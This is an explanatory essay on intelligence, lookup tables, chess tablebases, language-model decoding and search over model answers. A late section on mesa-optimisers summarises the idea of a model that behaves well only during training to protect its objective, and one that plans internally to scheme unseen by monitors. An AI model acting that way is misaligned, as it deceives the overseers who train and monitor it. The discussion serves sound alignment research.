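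The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within a week in *A Better Lesson*. He argued that human ingenuity had only moved elsewhere. Researchers no longer programmed the features of an image, for example, but they designed networks that treat a pattern the same way wherever it appears. AlphaGo's networks had this design too. Brooks also doubted that computing power would keep getting cheaper at the old rate. Max Welling, a machine-learning researcher, added that Go is an unusually favourable case. A program that knows the rules can generate as many games as its training requires, whereas data is scarce in a field such as medicine, and built-in knowledge is more valuable there.

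Deep Blue fits Sutton's account less well than he suggested, because its builders gave it thousands of hand-designed features and considered speed secondary. Chess 4.0 fits better, because it improved when Slate and Atkin removed a piece of human judgement. AlphaZero fits better still, although it used a search method that people had spent years developing.

Stockfish's later history partly supports each side. In 2023 its developers deleted the last of its hand-written evaluation rules because the neural network had made them useless. But the search still contains many rules about which moves to examine less deeply. People propose most of these rules, and volunteers' computers play thousands of games to test each change before the developers accept it.

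## Would a complete table of answers be intelligent?

DeepMind's chess network could play without searching because Stockfish had searched beforehand. In the extreme case, a program would store every answer and only look it up. In the test of machine thinking that Turing proposed in 1950, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Claude Shannon and John McCarthy objected in 1956 that a machine could pass by storing a suitable response to every possible input, which they thought would not fit our usual idea of thinking.

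### Block's machine

The philosopher Ned Block worked this idea out in detail in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). He imagines a list of every conversation two people could type in an hour. The list is finite because people can type only so many characters in that time. A huge team of programmers keeps only the conversations in which the second party always replies sensibly. To make the replies consistent, they might keep only those that one particular person, such as Block's Aunt Bertha, would give.

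When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and copies out the next sentence. After the judge's second message, it looks for conversations that begin with all three sentences so far, and so on. Block also describes a smaller version, a tree that stores only one reply to each thing the judge might type. The machine follows the branch that the judge has chosen, without ever exploring the tree.

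Block's target was the view that intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone says. His argument runs as follows:

1. A machine that stores a sensible reply for every possible one-hour conversation is logically possible.
2. Such a machine has the capacity to reply sensibly to anything a judge might type in that hour.
3. The machine is not intelligent, because all it does is find its place in a list and copy out the next line.
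4. The capacity to reply sensibly is therefore not enough for intelligence.

In Block's words, the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster". He concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it. Beings with quite different mental processes from ours, such as Martians, could still be intelligent, as long as those processes were not as simple as the machine's.

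Block used the story of Jones to answer the objection that he had merely given "intelligent" a new meaning. Jones plays two chess grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves in his game against the other. Spectators take him for a genius until they learn how he does it. Our ordinary idea of intelligence therefore already allows for misleading performances.

Newell and Simon could accept Block's conclusion, since they too judged a system by how it reaches its solutions. Legg and Hutter's formula counts only results, so they could not accept it. By their measure, the table would score as well as Aunt Bertha until its entries ran out.

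### How large the table would be

*The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (Shieber, 2007) estimates how long a conversation has to be before no table could cover it. The estimate uses Shannon's finding that English text carries about one bit of information per character, or five bits per word, which gives about $2^{5n}$ plausible texts of *n* words. In the tree version of Block's machine, only the judge's words create new branches, because the machine has just one reply to each message.

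The next table compares the number of branches with other large numbers. The figure of 10⁹⁰ bits is the physicist Seth Lloyd's estimate of how much information the observable universe can hold, ignoring gravity. Including gravity raises the limit to about 10¹²⁰ bits.

| Words typed by the judge | Branches | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10¹⁵ | 4 × 10¹⁴ chess positions with up to seven pieces |
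| 30 | 10⁴⁵ | 5 × 10⁴⁴ legal chess positions |
| 53 | 6 × 10⁷⁹ | 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe |
| 60 | 2 × 10⁹⁰ | 10⁹⁰ bits, ignoring gravity |
| 80 | 3 × 10¹²⁰ | 10¹²⁰ bits, including gravity |

A judge speaking at a normal 200 words a minute would say 80 words in 24 seconds. Shieber calculates that even if the universe could hold 10¹²⁰⁰ bits, it could not store a complete table of answers for conversations of about 800 words.

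These figures are low, because a judge can also type things nobody would expect. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, allows the judge up to 500 characters per turn, mostly in common words. That gives about 3 × 10³⁶⁷ possible messages in one turn, and more than 10¹⁸⁰⁰⁰ sequences of fifty messages. The table would also have to store delays with each reply, since Aunt Bertha should take longer to divide 40,803 by 203 than to add 347 and 702.

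### Does it matter that nobody could build it?

The philosopher Daniel Dennett heard an early version of Block's paper in 1978 and objected that an intelligent system must both give sensible replies and avoid an exponential explosion of search in producing them. This view is close to Newell and Simon's account, and Block quotes their sentence about averting that explosion.

The first of Block's two replies was that Dennett's condition concerns what goes on inside the system, so anyone who adopts it has already conceded that behaviour is not enough for intelligence. This is correct, but it does not weaken the classical view.

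Block's second reply was a dilemma. If an intelligent system must avoid exponential growth altogether, people may not qualify, because human thinking may only postpone the explosion long enough to be useful. If postponing it is enough, a table might qualify too. Block suggested limiting the table's conversation to Basic English, which has 850 words, or having it imitate somebody who gets bored and rambles.

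Arithmetic rules out the second half of the dilemma. Even if Basic English left only ten plausible choices for each word, a table covering 120 words from the judge would exhaust the universe's storage. Other tricks could save a huge number of entries, such as storing the judge's name and inserting it where needed. But as McDermott points out, this is ordinary programming, and a program that saved enough entries to fit in the universe would no longer be anything like a complete table.

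Block's main defence was that the table only has to be logically possible. If intelligence is just the capacity to reply sensibly, nothing could have that capacity and lack intelligence, even in a universe with different physics, so one imaginary exception is enough to refute the definition. He also speculated that matter might be infinitely divisible somewhere, so the table could fit inside a head. Shieber replies that the limit of 10¹²⁰ bits holds however finely matter divides.

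Shieber accepts the logical point but asks what a judge may conclude when a real machine passes. He compares the test to an interactive proof, a method from computer science in which a questioner checks a claim by asking random questions until the chance of being fooled is tiny. Suppose that a machine can handle fewer than half of all possible conversations. The probability that it nevertheless does well in at least three quarters of *k* conversations chosen at random is less than

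$$e^{-k/16}$$

For 100 conversations this probability is about 1 in 500, and for 1,000 it is about 1 in 10²⁷. A machine that keeps passing can therefore almost certainly handle at least half of all possible conversations. A table for half of them is still far too large, because halving the number of branches reduces the table only as much as shortening each conversation by one bit, or a fifth of a word. So the machine must do something other than look up complete conversations.

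Real judges tend to begin with a greeting and ask about familiar subjects rather than choose at random from all possible conversations, so a partial table would do better than its size suggests. To expose such a table, a judge has to ask for something unusual. Shieber's argument rules out memorised conversations, but it doesn't show that everything else that passes the test is intelligent.

In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), Scott Aaronson used the table to answer the physicist Roger Penrose, who had argued from Gödel's incompleteness theorem that no computer can match the understanding of human mathematicians. A table of every conversation up to a given length is finite, Aaronson replied, so a program that passes the Turing test exists in the mathematical sense. Anyone who believes that no computer could ever pass must therefore argue that passing would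 take too much time or memory, or that people could not find the program, and nobody has proved either claim.

Aaronson also considered the idea that a compact program would be intelligent or conscious because it was compact. To explain how such a small program could converse so well, we would have to suppose that it represents concepts, learns and reasons. He found the idea extremely interesting but declined to endorse it. It seems reasonable to infer rich processing from small size, but that makes small size evidence of intelligence rather than what makes the program intelligent.

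### Adding numbers by the book

John Searle's Chinese room thought experiment also depends on what a stored set of instructions contains. Searle imagined following a rule book that let him answer messages in fluent Chinese without understanding a word. *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?* (Levesque, 2009) replaces the conversation with adding up twenty ten-digit numbers, a task that we understand completely.

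The person in Levesque's room does not know how to add, and instead looks up the sum of twenty numbers in Book A. The book has ten billion chapters, each with ten billion sections, and so on for twenty levels. The first number gives the chapter, the second gives the section, and after the twentieth the person finds the total printed on the page. Book A could not exist, because it would need 10²⁰⁰ entries.

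Book B is the size of a pamphlet. It has a table of the sums of all pairs of single digits and instructions for working through the columns from right to left and carrying. Levesque argues that a person who memorises Book B does know how to add, even if they have never heard of addition.

Book B also contains a small table, and making it larger would not change the conclusion. Levesque imagines a device that stores the sum of every pair of ten-digit numbers, which takes 10²⁰ entries and is about the most he thought anyone could build. Someone who uses it repeatedly to add up a long list is still adding, in base ten billion instead of base ten, but someone who only ever looks up one pair is not. Using a table counts as adding if the method extends to longer lists, which Book A's method does not.

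Levesque concludes that faking stops working once a task is too complex for a table. He asks why faking Chinese should be easier than faking the addition of twenty numbers, which nobody can do. The comparison is persuasive against tables but less so against other kinds of fakery. We know exactly what addition is, so we can accept any general method that takes the numbers apart and combines the results correctly. We have no comparable account of understanding a conversation, and a compact program might hold one in a way that we would hesitate to call understanding.

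### Whose intelligence is it?

Many people respond to Block's machine by saying that the intelligence belongs to whoever filled the table. Block agreed, because if the machine makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of it. But he denied that this is true of every machine. A machine with its own general methods for learning and solving problems, he argued, would itself be intelligent, just as children are intelligent even though their parents taught them.

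In a footnote, however, Block adds that the machine would be just as unintelligent if its table had arisen by cosmic accident. He therefore calls it unintelligent because what it does is extremely simple. The programmers' work only explains why its replies make sense.

McDermott attacks this reason, the third premise. Suppose scientists had a computer model of Aunt Bertha's mind. In an hour, the model could pass through only a finite number of states, and an automatic procedure could in principle convert it into a table of everything it would say. McDermott regards the table as an optimised version of the model, so he argues that anyone who considers the model intelligent should consider the table intelligent too. He thinks people dismiss the table because they focus on the trivial lookup program and forget the enormous structure it consults.

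He is right that the third premise is appealing largely because of that picture. But filling in each reply requires computing what the model would say at that point, which presumably takes much the same processing as running the model. If that processing is thinking, it happened during the conversion, and the finished table only stores the results.

### Chess endgame tables

Complete tables exist for parts of chess. An endgame table gives the exact result of every position with a certain number of pieces. A program can play these positions perfectly by looking up the result of each legal move and choosing the best one, without looking any further ahead.

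The largest complete set covers positions with up to seven pieces. According to ChessBase's *8 piece endgame tablebases first findings and interview*, the first public version took up about 140 terabytes in 2012, and Ronald de Man's more compact Syzygy format reduced this to a little over 18. Syzygy uses about a third of a bit per position. Lichess' *7 piece syzygy tablebases are complete* reports that Bojun Guo spent five months generating the Syzygy tables on two machines, one of which could run 384 threads.

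Compression makes a table slower to use. In *Comparing Lossless Compression Methods for Chess Endgame Data*, Gomboc, Shelton and colleagues tested three alternatives to Syzygy and found that Syzygy was the most compact but had the slowest lookups. Recovering each entry from a compressed table takes some computation, so there is no sharp line between a table and a program.

Work on eight-piece tables is at an early stage. ChessBase notes that each extra piece has multiplied the storage by more than 100, which suggests at least 2,000 terabytes for the full set. One eight-piece ending alone has 87,076,702,767,652 legal positions, according to a count by Kirill Kryukov that appears in *Tablebase suggestion* (2026), a TalkChess forum discussion. A programmer on the same forum is developing a generator for these tables and, in *disk-based 8-piece TB generator*, estimates that the largest files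 will take up about 5 terabytes each. Marc Bourzutschky has produced tables for many of the eight-piece positions that arise in practice. These tables, whose release Lichess announced in *Op1*, take up 63 tebibytes, or about 69 terabytes.

The programs did the searching when they built the tables, working backwards from finished positions, as Schaeffer's team did for checkers. In a forum reply, a Lichess contributor confirmed that the generator "really had to enumerate all the positions". This was brute force, so on the classical view neither building the tables nor using them shows any intelligence about chess.

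This case does not fit the reply that the intelligence belongs to whoever filled the table. *Eight-piece tablebases* reports that in one ending, a queen and knight against a rook, bishop and knight, the stronger side can need 517 moves to win. Under normal rules, the defender could claim a draw long before that. Neither Guo nor de Man thought of those moves. They and others needed intelligence to design the generator and the file format, but the generator found the moves by applying the rules of chess to every position.

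A generator can do this only because the rules define checkmate, which gives it a test to work backwards from. No such rule determines whether a reply from Aunt Bertha is sensible, so a person, or some model of Aunt Bertha, would have to judge every entry in a conversation table.

### Are language models tables?

Critics of language models have often suspected them of repeating stored text. In 2021 Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues called them "stochastic parrots" that stitch together pieces of language from their training data. In 2024 the philosophers Raphaël Millière and Cameron Buckner compared language models with Block's machine. They thought the models' ability to combine what they have learned in flexible ways counts against the comparison, though a good test score may still reflect memorised answers.

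A language model cannot be a complete table, because it is much too small. Moonshot's Kimi K2, released in 2025, has about a trillion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. At 16 bits each, they take up 2 terabytes, about a ninth of the size of the seven-piece chess tables. A conversation table of that size, with only one bit for each branch, would run out of space before the judge had typed nine words.

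The model could not even store all the text it learned from. Moonshot trained Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens, which contain roughly 6 × 10¹³ bits of information at about four characters per token and one bit per character. That is almost four times what the parameters can store. During training, a model must therefore keep regularities and discard most of the wording, although it can reproduce some passages word for word, especially ones that occur often in the training data.

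A partial table could still account for good answers to common questions, but not for answers that nobody had written down, such as the new algorithm for 3-SAT that an internal Claude model found in October 2026. Showing that a model is not a table does not show that it is intelligent, however. If Block is right that the internal process matters, one has to look at how the model produces its answers.

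In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how the model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One part of the network estimates the approximate size of the sum. Another part works like a small table of last digits, in which 6 and 9 give 5. The model combines the two to get 95. Like Levesque's Book B, it uses a small table to produce sums that the table does not contain, though its method is different.

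## How a language model picks one text out of all possible texts

Most requests to a language model, unlike a sum such as 36 + 59, have a huge number of acceptable replies and a far larger number of useless ones. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens that writes a reply of 100 tokens has 100,000¹⁰⁰, or 10⁵⁰⁰, sequences to choose from, compared with Shannon's estimate of 10¹²⁰ possible games of chess. Yet a model typically writes a reply of this length in a few seconds.

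### One token at a time

A language model builds its reply one token at a time, without ever comparing whole replies. It processes the prompt and computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. A decoding rule then picks one token. The program adds this token to the text and runs the model again to get probabilities for the next position. This continues until the rule picks a special token that ends the reply.

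The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

$$P(y_1,\dots,y_n \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} P(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Here *x* is the prompt and *y*ₜ is the token at position *t*. For a reply of 100 tokens, the model calculates 100 × 100,000, or ten million, probabilities. But a model that writes a single reply follows only one path down the tree of possible replies.

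Decoding rules differ in how they choose a sequence of words. Suppose a model can give only three replies to an invitation: "Yes please" with probability 45 per cent, "No thanks" with 30 per cent and "No sorry" with 25 per cent. The probability that the first word is "No" is therefore 55 per cent.

Greedy choice always takes the most probable next token. It picks "No" and then "thanks", so it misses "Yes please", the most probable reply. *Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey of decoding methods, explains that greedy choices are only locally optimal, because a very probable word may come only after a less probable one.

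Beam search, which dates from speech recognition in the 1970s, keeps several partial texts at once. At each step it extends each of them with every possible token, then keeps the *K* most probable results. With *K* = 2, it keeps both "Yes" and "No" after the first step and finds "Yes please" at the second. With *K* = 5 and a vocabulary of 100,000, it scores 500,000 extensions at each step and keeps only five, so it can still discard the beginning of the most probable text.

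Sampling picks each token at random according to its probability, so it gives "Yes please" 45 per cent of the time. In a long reply, small risks add up. If unsuitable tokens have a combined probability of 1 per cent at every step, only about 37 per cent of 100-token replies will avoid them all. Developers therefore often restrict the draw to the *k* most probable tokens (top-*k* sampling), or to the smallest group whose probabilities add up to a chosen total such as 90 per cent (top-*p* sampling). They can also lower the temperature *T*, which replaces each token's probability *p* with

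$$\frac{p^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. A temperature of 1 changes nothing. As the temperature approaches 0, sampling turns into greedy choice.

According to the textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), sampling is now more common than beam search for open-ended text because its results are more varied. But translation allows less freedom, and when *Beyond Decoder-only* (2025) compared the two methods on translation with language models, beam search was slower but consistently gave better results.

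### Selection in bits

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, proposed a way to measure how much selection a result requires in *Measuring Optimization Power*, an essay from 2008. Rank all the possible outcomes, count those at least as good as the one achieved, and divide by the total. The selection, in bits, is the base-2 logarithm of the inverse of this fraction:

$$\text{bits} = \log_2 \frac{\text{size of the space}}{\text{number of outcomes at least as good}}$$

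Achieving the second-best of eight outcomes takes log₂(8/2), or 2 bits. Each further bit halves the share of outcomes that would do.

Suppose that 10⁵⁰ of the 10⁵⁰⁰ possible replies are acceptable. Finding an acceptable one takes log₂ 10⁴⁵⁰, or about 1,495, bits of selection. If one in eight of the model's replies is acceptable, drawing replies until an acceptable one appears supplies only the last 3 bits. The trained model supplies the other 1,492, or about 15 bits per token. Most of the selection therefore took place during training, much as Stockfish had done the searching for DeepMind's chess network beforehand.

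These figures assume that every sequence of tokens was equally likely at the start. Nearly all such sequences are gibberish, so most of the 1,495 bits go into producing English at all. At one bit of information per character and four characters per token, there are about 2⁴⁰⁰, or 10¹²⁰, plausible English texts of 100 tokens. Starting from those instead gives a much smaller figure for the same reply:

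| Starting point | Chance of an acceptable reply | Selection |
|---|---|---|
| All token sequences equally likely | 10⁻⁴⁵⁰ | 1,495 bits |
| All plausible English texts equally likely | 4 × 10⁻⁷¹ | 234 bits |
| Replies drawn from the trained model | 1 in 8 | 3 bits |

Yudkowsky said explicitly that the measure depends on what one would expect without optimisation. *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a 2023 review, therefore replaces counting with a default probability distribution over outcomes. One reader replied that finding the right default was "the entire problem", pointing out that getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, though the outcome is the same.

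The measure also ignores effort, as a commenter on Yudkowsky's original essay objected. A machine that typed random tokens and checked each result would need about 10⁴⁵⁰ attempts to find an acceptable reply, but would score the same 1,495 bits as a model that succeeded on its first attempt. The measure describes how demanding the result was, while Newell and Simon's account of intelligence concerns how little searching was needed to find it.

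### When the most probable text is empty

Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, showed that a translation model's most probable output can be much worse than the best translation, because the model's probabilities don't reliably measure quality. They found an English-to-German model's most probable translation of each of 2,169 sentences.

Stahlberg and Byrne could not try every translation, but they could rule many out early because a partial translation can only become less probable as it gets longer. They used beam search to find a good complete translation, then explored the tree and abandoned any partial translation that was already less probable than the best complete one found so far. Like alpha-beta pruning, this method never discards the best result, which here is the most probable translation. The last column of the table gives the BLEU score, which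 measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Method | Missed the most probable translation | Gave an empty translation | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy choice | 73.6% | 0% | 29.3 |
| Beam search, *K* = 10 | 57.7% | 0% | 30.3 |
| Exact search | 0% | 51.8% | 2.1 |

For more than half the sentences, the most probable translation was empty, containing only the token that ends the reply. The two ordinary methods worked well because they usually failed to find the most probable translation.

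Every extra token multiplies a text's probability by a number below 1. If each word of a good translation has a probability of one half, a translation of 14 words has a probability of about 1 in 16,000. A model that gives the empty translation a probability of 1 in 10,000 therefore ranks it above the good one. A long sentence also has many good translations, and the probability is split among them. For nearly all sentences of more than 40 tokens, the empty translation was the most probable output.

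Most of the problem was length. For the shorter sentences where the calculation was feasible, Stahlberg and Byrne searched for the most probable translation of the same length as the human one. These translations scored 37.9, slightly better than the 37.0 for beam search.

They blamed the model, but Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023) argue in *MAP's not dead yet* that even a perfect model would have this problem. For example, a scientific paper might have 2¹⁰⁰ equally good abstracts, while one training example in a trillion contains one of ten bad texts instead. A perfect model would then give each bad text a probability of 10⁻¹³ and each good one about 10⁻³⁰. The ten most probable texts would all be bad, but sampling from the model would produce one of them only about once in a trillion draws.

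Other kinds of error affect sampled text but not the most probable text. In another of Yoshida and colleagues' examples, a model has learned from 100-word stories in which each word has a one-in-ten chance of being misspelt. A sampled story will contain about ten errors, and about one in 38,000 will contain none. But the most probable story has no errors, because each word is more likely to be spelt correctly than misspelt.

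Yoshida and colleagues also ran exact searches on language models with 7 billion parameters. The most probable reply of the basic LLaMA model was empty for 70.7 per cent of 1,000 prompts. For two versions trained further to follow instructions, the figures were 16 and 7.7 per cent. The most probable reply was empty more often for open-ended requests than for factual questions with one answer.

Nobody appears to have published an exact search of a leading model from 2025 or 2026. Training to follow instructions clearly reduces the number of empty replies and may have made them rare in current models. But Yoshida and colleagues' argument applies however good a model becomes, if a request has enough acceptable replies and the training data contains a little repetitive noise.

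There is also recent evidence that language models can still assign high probability to bad text. *Low-Perplexity LLM-Generated Sequences and Where To Find Them* (2025) reports that a model assigned surprisingly high probability to text in which it had begun to repeat itself in a loop. *LZ Penalty* (2025) documents such a loop in Gemini 2.5 Pro, then one of Google's leading models, though it calls these failures uncommon.

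Searching harder can also fail to help on reasoning problems. In *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026) tested beam search on 5,975 questions with three 7-billion-parameter models. When the models' own probabilities guided the search, it gave no benefit at any beam width. They explain that every score contains some error, so the more candidates a program compares, the more likely the winner's score is too high.

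Sampling is unlikely to produce the most probable text, because even that text has a tiny probability. If a coin lands heads 80 per cent of the time, the most likely sequence of 100 tosses is all heads, but its chance is only about 1 in 5 billion, and a typical sequence has about 20 tails. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) argues that human writing similarly mixes predictable words with surprising ones, so a text made only of the most likely words would be flat and repetitive.

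### Sampling from a sharpened distribution

Favouring more probable texts somewhat can still improve answers considerably. Power sampling raises the probability *p* of each complete text to a power α greater than 1, then rescales the results to add up to 1. This favours texts that were already probable. It resembles lowering the temperature, but Karan and Du (2025) point out in *Reasoning with Sampling* that the two differ.

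The difference shows up in the replies to the invitation. A temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities of single tokens, while power sampling with α = 2 squares those of whole replies:

| Reply | Original | Temperature 0.5 | Power sampling, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes please | 45% | 40% | 57% |
| No thanks | 30% | 35% | 25% |
| No sorry | 25% | 25% | 18% |

Lowering the temperature makes the model less likely to produce the most probable reply, because it favours "No" at the first step regardless of what follows. Power sampling takes the whole reply into account, so in a mathematical argument it can favour an unusual first step that leads to one very probable solution over a common first step that leads to many improbable ones.

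Computing the sharpened probabilities exactly would mean adding up a term for every possible text. Karan and Du approximate them with a random search. Their program picks a random point in the text, generates a new continuation from there and compares the old and new versions. It always accepts the new version if it is sufficiently more probable, and sometimes accepts it even if it is less probable, so it can escape false peaks where hill-climbing would get stuck.

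On 500 competition mathematics problems, the model Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered 49.6 per cent correctly with ordinary sampling, 69.0 per cent at low temperature and 74.8 per cent with power sampling. Further training with reinforcement learning raised the score to 78.5 per cent. Power sampling needed no extra training but generated almost nine times as many tokens. Later methods are more efficient, and *Power-SMC* (2026) reports similar accuracy at 7 to 40 times the speed.

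Karan and Du found that an α of 4 worked best. If α is very large, the program accepts only changes that make the text more probable, which is close to searching for the most probable text. A moderate α uses the model's probabilities as an imperfect guide to quality.

Even moderate sharpening can do harm if the user draws several answers and takes the most common one. Suppose three different solutions lead to the right answer, each with a probability of 20 per cent, and a single wrong solution has a probability of 30 per cent. The right answer leads by 60 to 30. With α = 4 and no other likely solutions, the wrong answer leads by about 63 to 37. Yang, Sun and Ma (2026), in *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers*, found that power sampling made such votes less accurate in seven of nine tests, by up to 18.5 percentage points. Accuracy could fall even when the total probability of correct solutions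 rose, because the strongest wrong answer gained more.

### Does the model plan ahead?

A language model could have made its 1,492 bits of selection by recognising what usually comes next, by searching internally, or by some mixture of the two. The measure depends only on the result, so it cannot distinguish between these. From the outside, generation looks like recognition. *Tree of Thoughts as a Classical Heuristic Search Problem* (Sharon, 2026) notes that standard decoding rules have little ability to assess progress halfway through an argument and go back. A model can write out several attempts and reject some of them, but each token still comes from one pass through a fixed number of layers.

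A language model may prepare for words it has not yet written, as Leela's chess network does for later moves. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) looked for this in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Internal features that stand for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

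When the team then suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote a line ending in "habit" instead. In a test on 25 other poems, they activated the feature for a chosen word, "rabbit" or "green", and the model ended its line with that word 70 per cent of the time. It also adapted the rest of the line. A poem that began "The silver moon casts its gentle light" continued with "Upon the meadow's verdant green". However, the team found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined. Their method may have missed the others, or the model may not always plan.

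*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) sets out two conditions for calling such behaviour planning. An internal representation of a later word must cause the model both to produce that word and to write suitable text before it. Predicting the later word from the model's internal state is not enough, because a program that always prints the even numbers in order is predictable without planning.

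One test used the sentence "Someone who handles financial records is", which calls for "an accountant". To choose "an" over "a", a model needs some idea of the noun that will follow. Of the five Qwen-3 models tested, only the largest, with 14 billion parameters, usually chose "an" when it was right. The smallest always chose "a". Suppressing the features for the planned noun made the models less likely to choose "an", as one would expect if they were planning. In couplets, even the large models often settled on a rhyme early but seldom adapted the line to lead up to it.

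Other results on rhymes are mixed. *What's the plan?* (2026) altered the internal states of 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, and in every model this could change both the rhyme and the words leading up to it. Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, found no plan for the rhyme in four models with up to 2.6 billion parameters. Jacopin replaced a model's entire internal state at the line break with the state from a poem with a different rhyme. This changed the rhyme in only 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 when nothing was replaced.

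Jacopin does not think this refutes the work on Claude, since the models were much smaller and the tools less detailed. The disagreement with *What's the plan?* is harder to explain by model size, because the two studies covered some models of similar size. The results may differ because the studies intervened on the models in different ways.

There is good evidence that some models prepare for a later word, at least over a single line. The evidence that they search is weaker. Claude 3.5 Haiku had "rabbit" and "habit" active together, which looks like a generator with two candidates, but nobody has shown that the model works out a line for each and compares them.

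### Internal search as the definition of an optimiser

Whether a model searches internally matters to researchers in AI alignment, who try to ensure that AI systems pursue the goals people intend. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Evan Hubinger and colleagues defined an optimiser as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective represented explicitly inside it. A bottle cap is very good at keeping water in a bottle, but it is not an optimiser by this definition, because the person who designed it considered the alternatives and the cap itself does no searching.

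Training is an optimiser in this sense, because it searches through possible settings of a model's parameters for ones that score well. Hubinger and colleagues asked what happens if the resulting model is also an optimiser, which they called a mesa-optimiser. Training selects a model for its behaviour, so the model's own objective might match the intended one on the training examples but differ in unfamiliar situations, where the model could search competently for the wrong thing. They also considered a model that understands it is in training and behaves well only to prevent training from changing its objective.

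One reason to look for planning inside language models, as Hanna and Ameisen point out, is that a model able to plan without writing its plan down could scheme without alerting the people or programs that monitor its output.

One objection is that the definition is hard to apply to a neural network. A chess program with a tree search has a list of positions and a function that scores them, but a network may have nothing so easy to identify. Lindsey and colleagues' rhyme features represent possible endings, but to count as an optimiser, the model would also need an explicit objective and a process that looks for endings that satisfy it. It is unclear what pattern of activity would qualify.

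Another objection is that a system can push reliably towards an outcome without searching. In 2020, Alex Flint proposed defining optimisation by behaviour instead, as a tendency to end up in a small set of states from many starting points, even after disturbances. A room controlled by a thermostat fits this definition, though the thermostat compares no alternatives. Block's conversation table is another example, since a table filled in by a dangerous planner would give exactly the planner's replies without searching for them.

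A system can also learn the wrong goal without searching. In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to collect a coin in the video game CoinRun, always placing the coin at the far right of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the right-hand end. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, and they can detect it from behaviour alone.

This weakens the case for judging whether a system is dangerous by whether it searches internally, but knowing whether it searches can still help predict what it will do. If the CoinRun agent had only learned a habit of running right, it might fail on a level that required a detour to the left. An agent that searched for routes to the right-hand end would be more likely to find the detour, though it would be no more likely to go after the coin.

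## Sampling, checking and searching over a language model's answers

Whether or not a language model searches internally, a separate program can search over its answers. The simplest way is to draw many answers to the same question and keep one. A verifier, which may be a program, another model or a person, tests the answers.

### What repeated draws add

Suppose that each answer has a probability *p* of being right, independently of the others. All *n* answers are then wrong with probability $(1-p)^n$, so the chance that at least one is right is

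$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If one answer in eight is acceptable, eight draws produce at least one acceptable answer about 66 per cent of the time. If only one in 100 is acceptable, it takes about 300 draws to have a 95 per cent chance of getting one. In general, a 95 per cent chance requires about 3/*p* draws, where *p* is the probability that a single answer is acceptable, so the method is practical only if the model already has a reasonable chance of producing a good answer.

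Best-of-*n* keeps the answer that the verifier scores highest. It can return a particular answer only if that answer is among the *n* draws, and the chance of this is at most *n* times the chance in a single draw. Best-of-*n* therefore makes any answer, or any group of answers such as all the right ones, at most *n* times as likely, which adds at most log₂ *n* bits of selection. A thousand draws add at most 10 bits and a million at most 20, compared with the 1,492 bits that training supplied in the earlier example of a 100-token reply.

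The average effect is smaller still. One can measure it by averaging, over the answers best-of-*n* returns, the logarithm of how many times likelier it has made each one. Researchers often gave this average as ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, or about 8.5 bits for 1,000 draws. In *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved that the formula is only an upper limit. If a model has just two answers and gives each half the time, best-of-*n* can at most make the better one certain, which doubles its probability, an effect of 1 bit, however large *n* is. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) extends the limit to a family of related measures. As a measure puts more weight on the answers whose probability has risen most, its limit approaches log₂ *n*.

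### Large Language Monkeys

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, measured the share of problems that a model solves in at least one of many attempts, which they call coverage. The title refers to the same typing monkeys that gave the British Museum algorithm its name. Some of the increases were very large:

| Model | Task | One attempt | Many attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
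| Gemma-2B | Competitive programming | 0.02% | 7.1% (10,000 attempts) |
| Pythia-160M | Competition mathematics | 0.27% | 57% (10,000 attempts) |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct | Repairing real software | 15.9% | 56% (250 attempts) |

The best system of the time solved 43 per cent of the software repair problems with a single attempt at each. Repeated attempts could also save money. DeepSeek's model solved 29.6 per cent with five attempts per problem, for $10.80 in total, while GPT-4o solved 24 per cent with one attempt per problem, for $39. But none of the eight Pythia models solved any of the competitive programming problems, even with 10,000 attempts at each.

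Putting a model's average success rate into the formula for *n* draws overestimates the share of problems it will solve. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves competition problems from the MATH collection 27 per cent of the time on average. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts at each would solve 96 per cent of them. Using the success rate for each problem instead gives only 61 per cent, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

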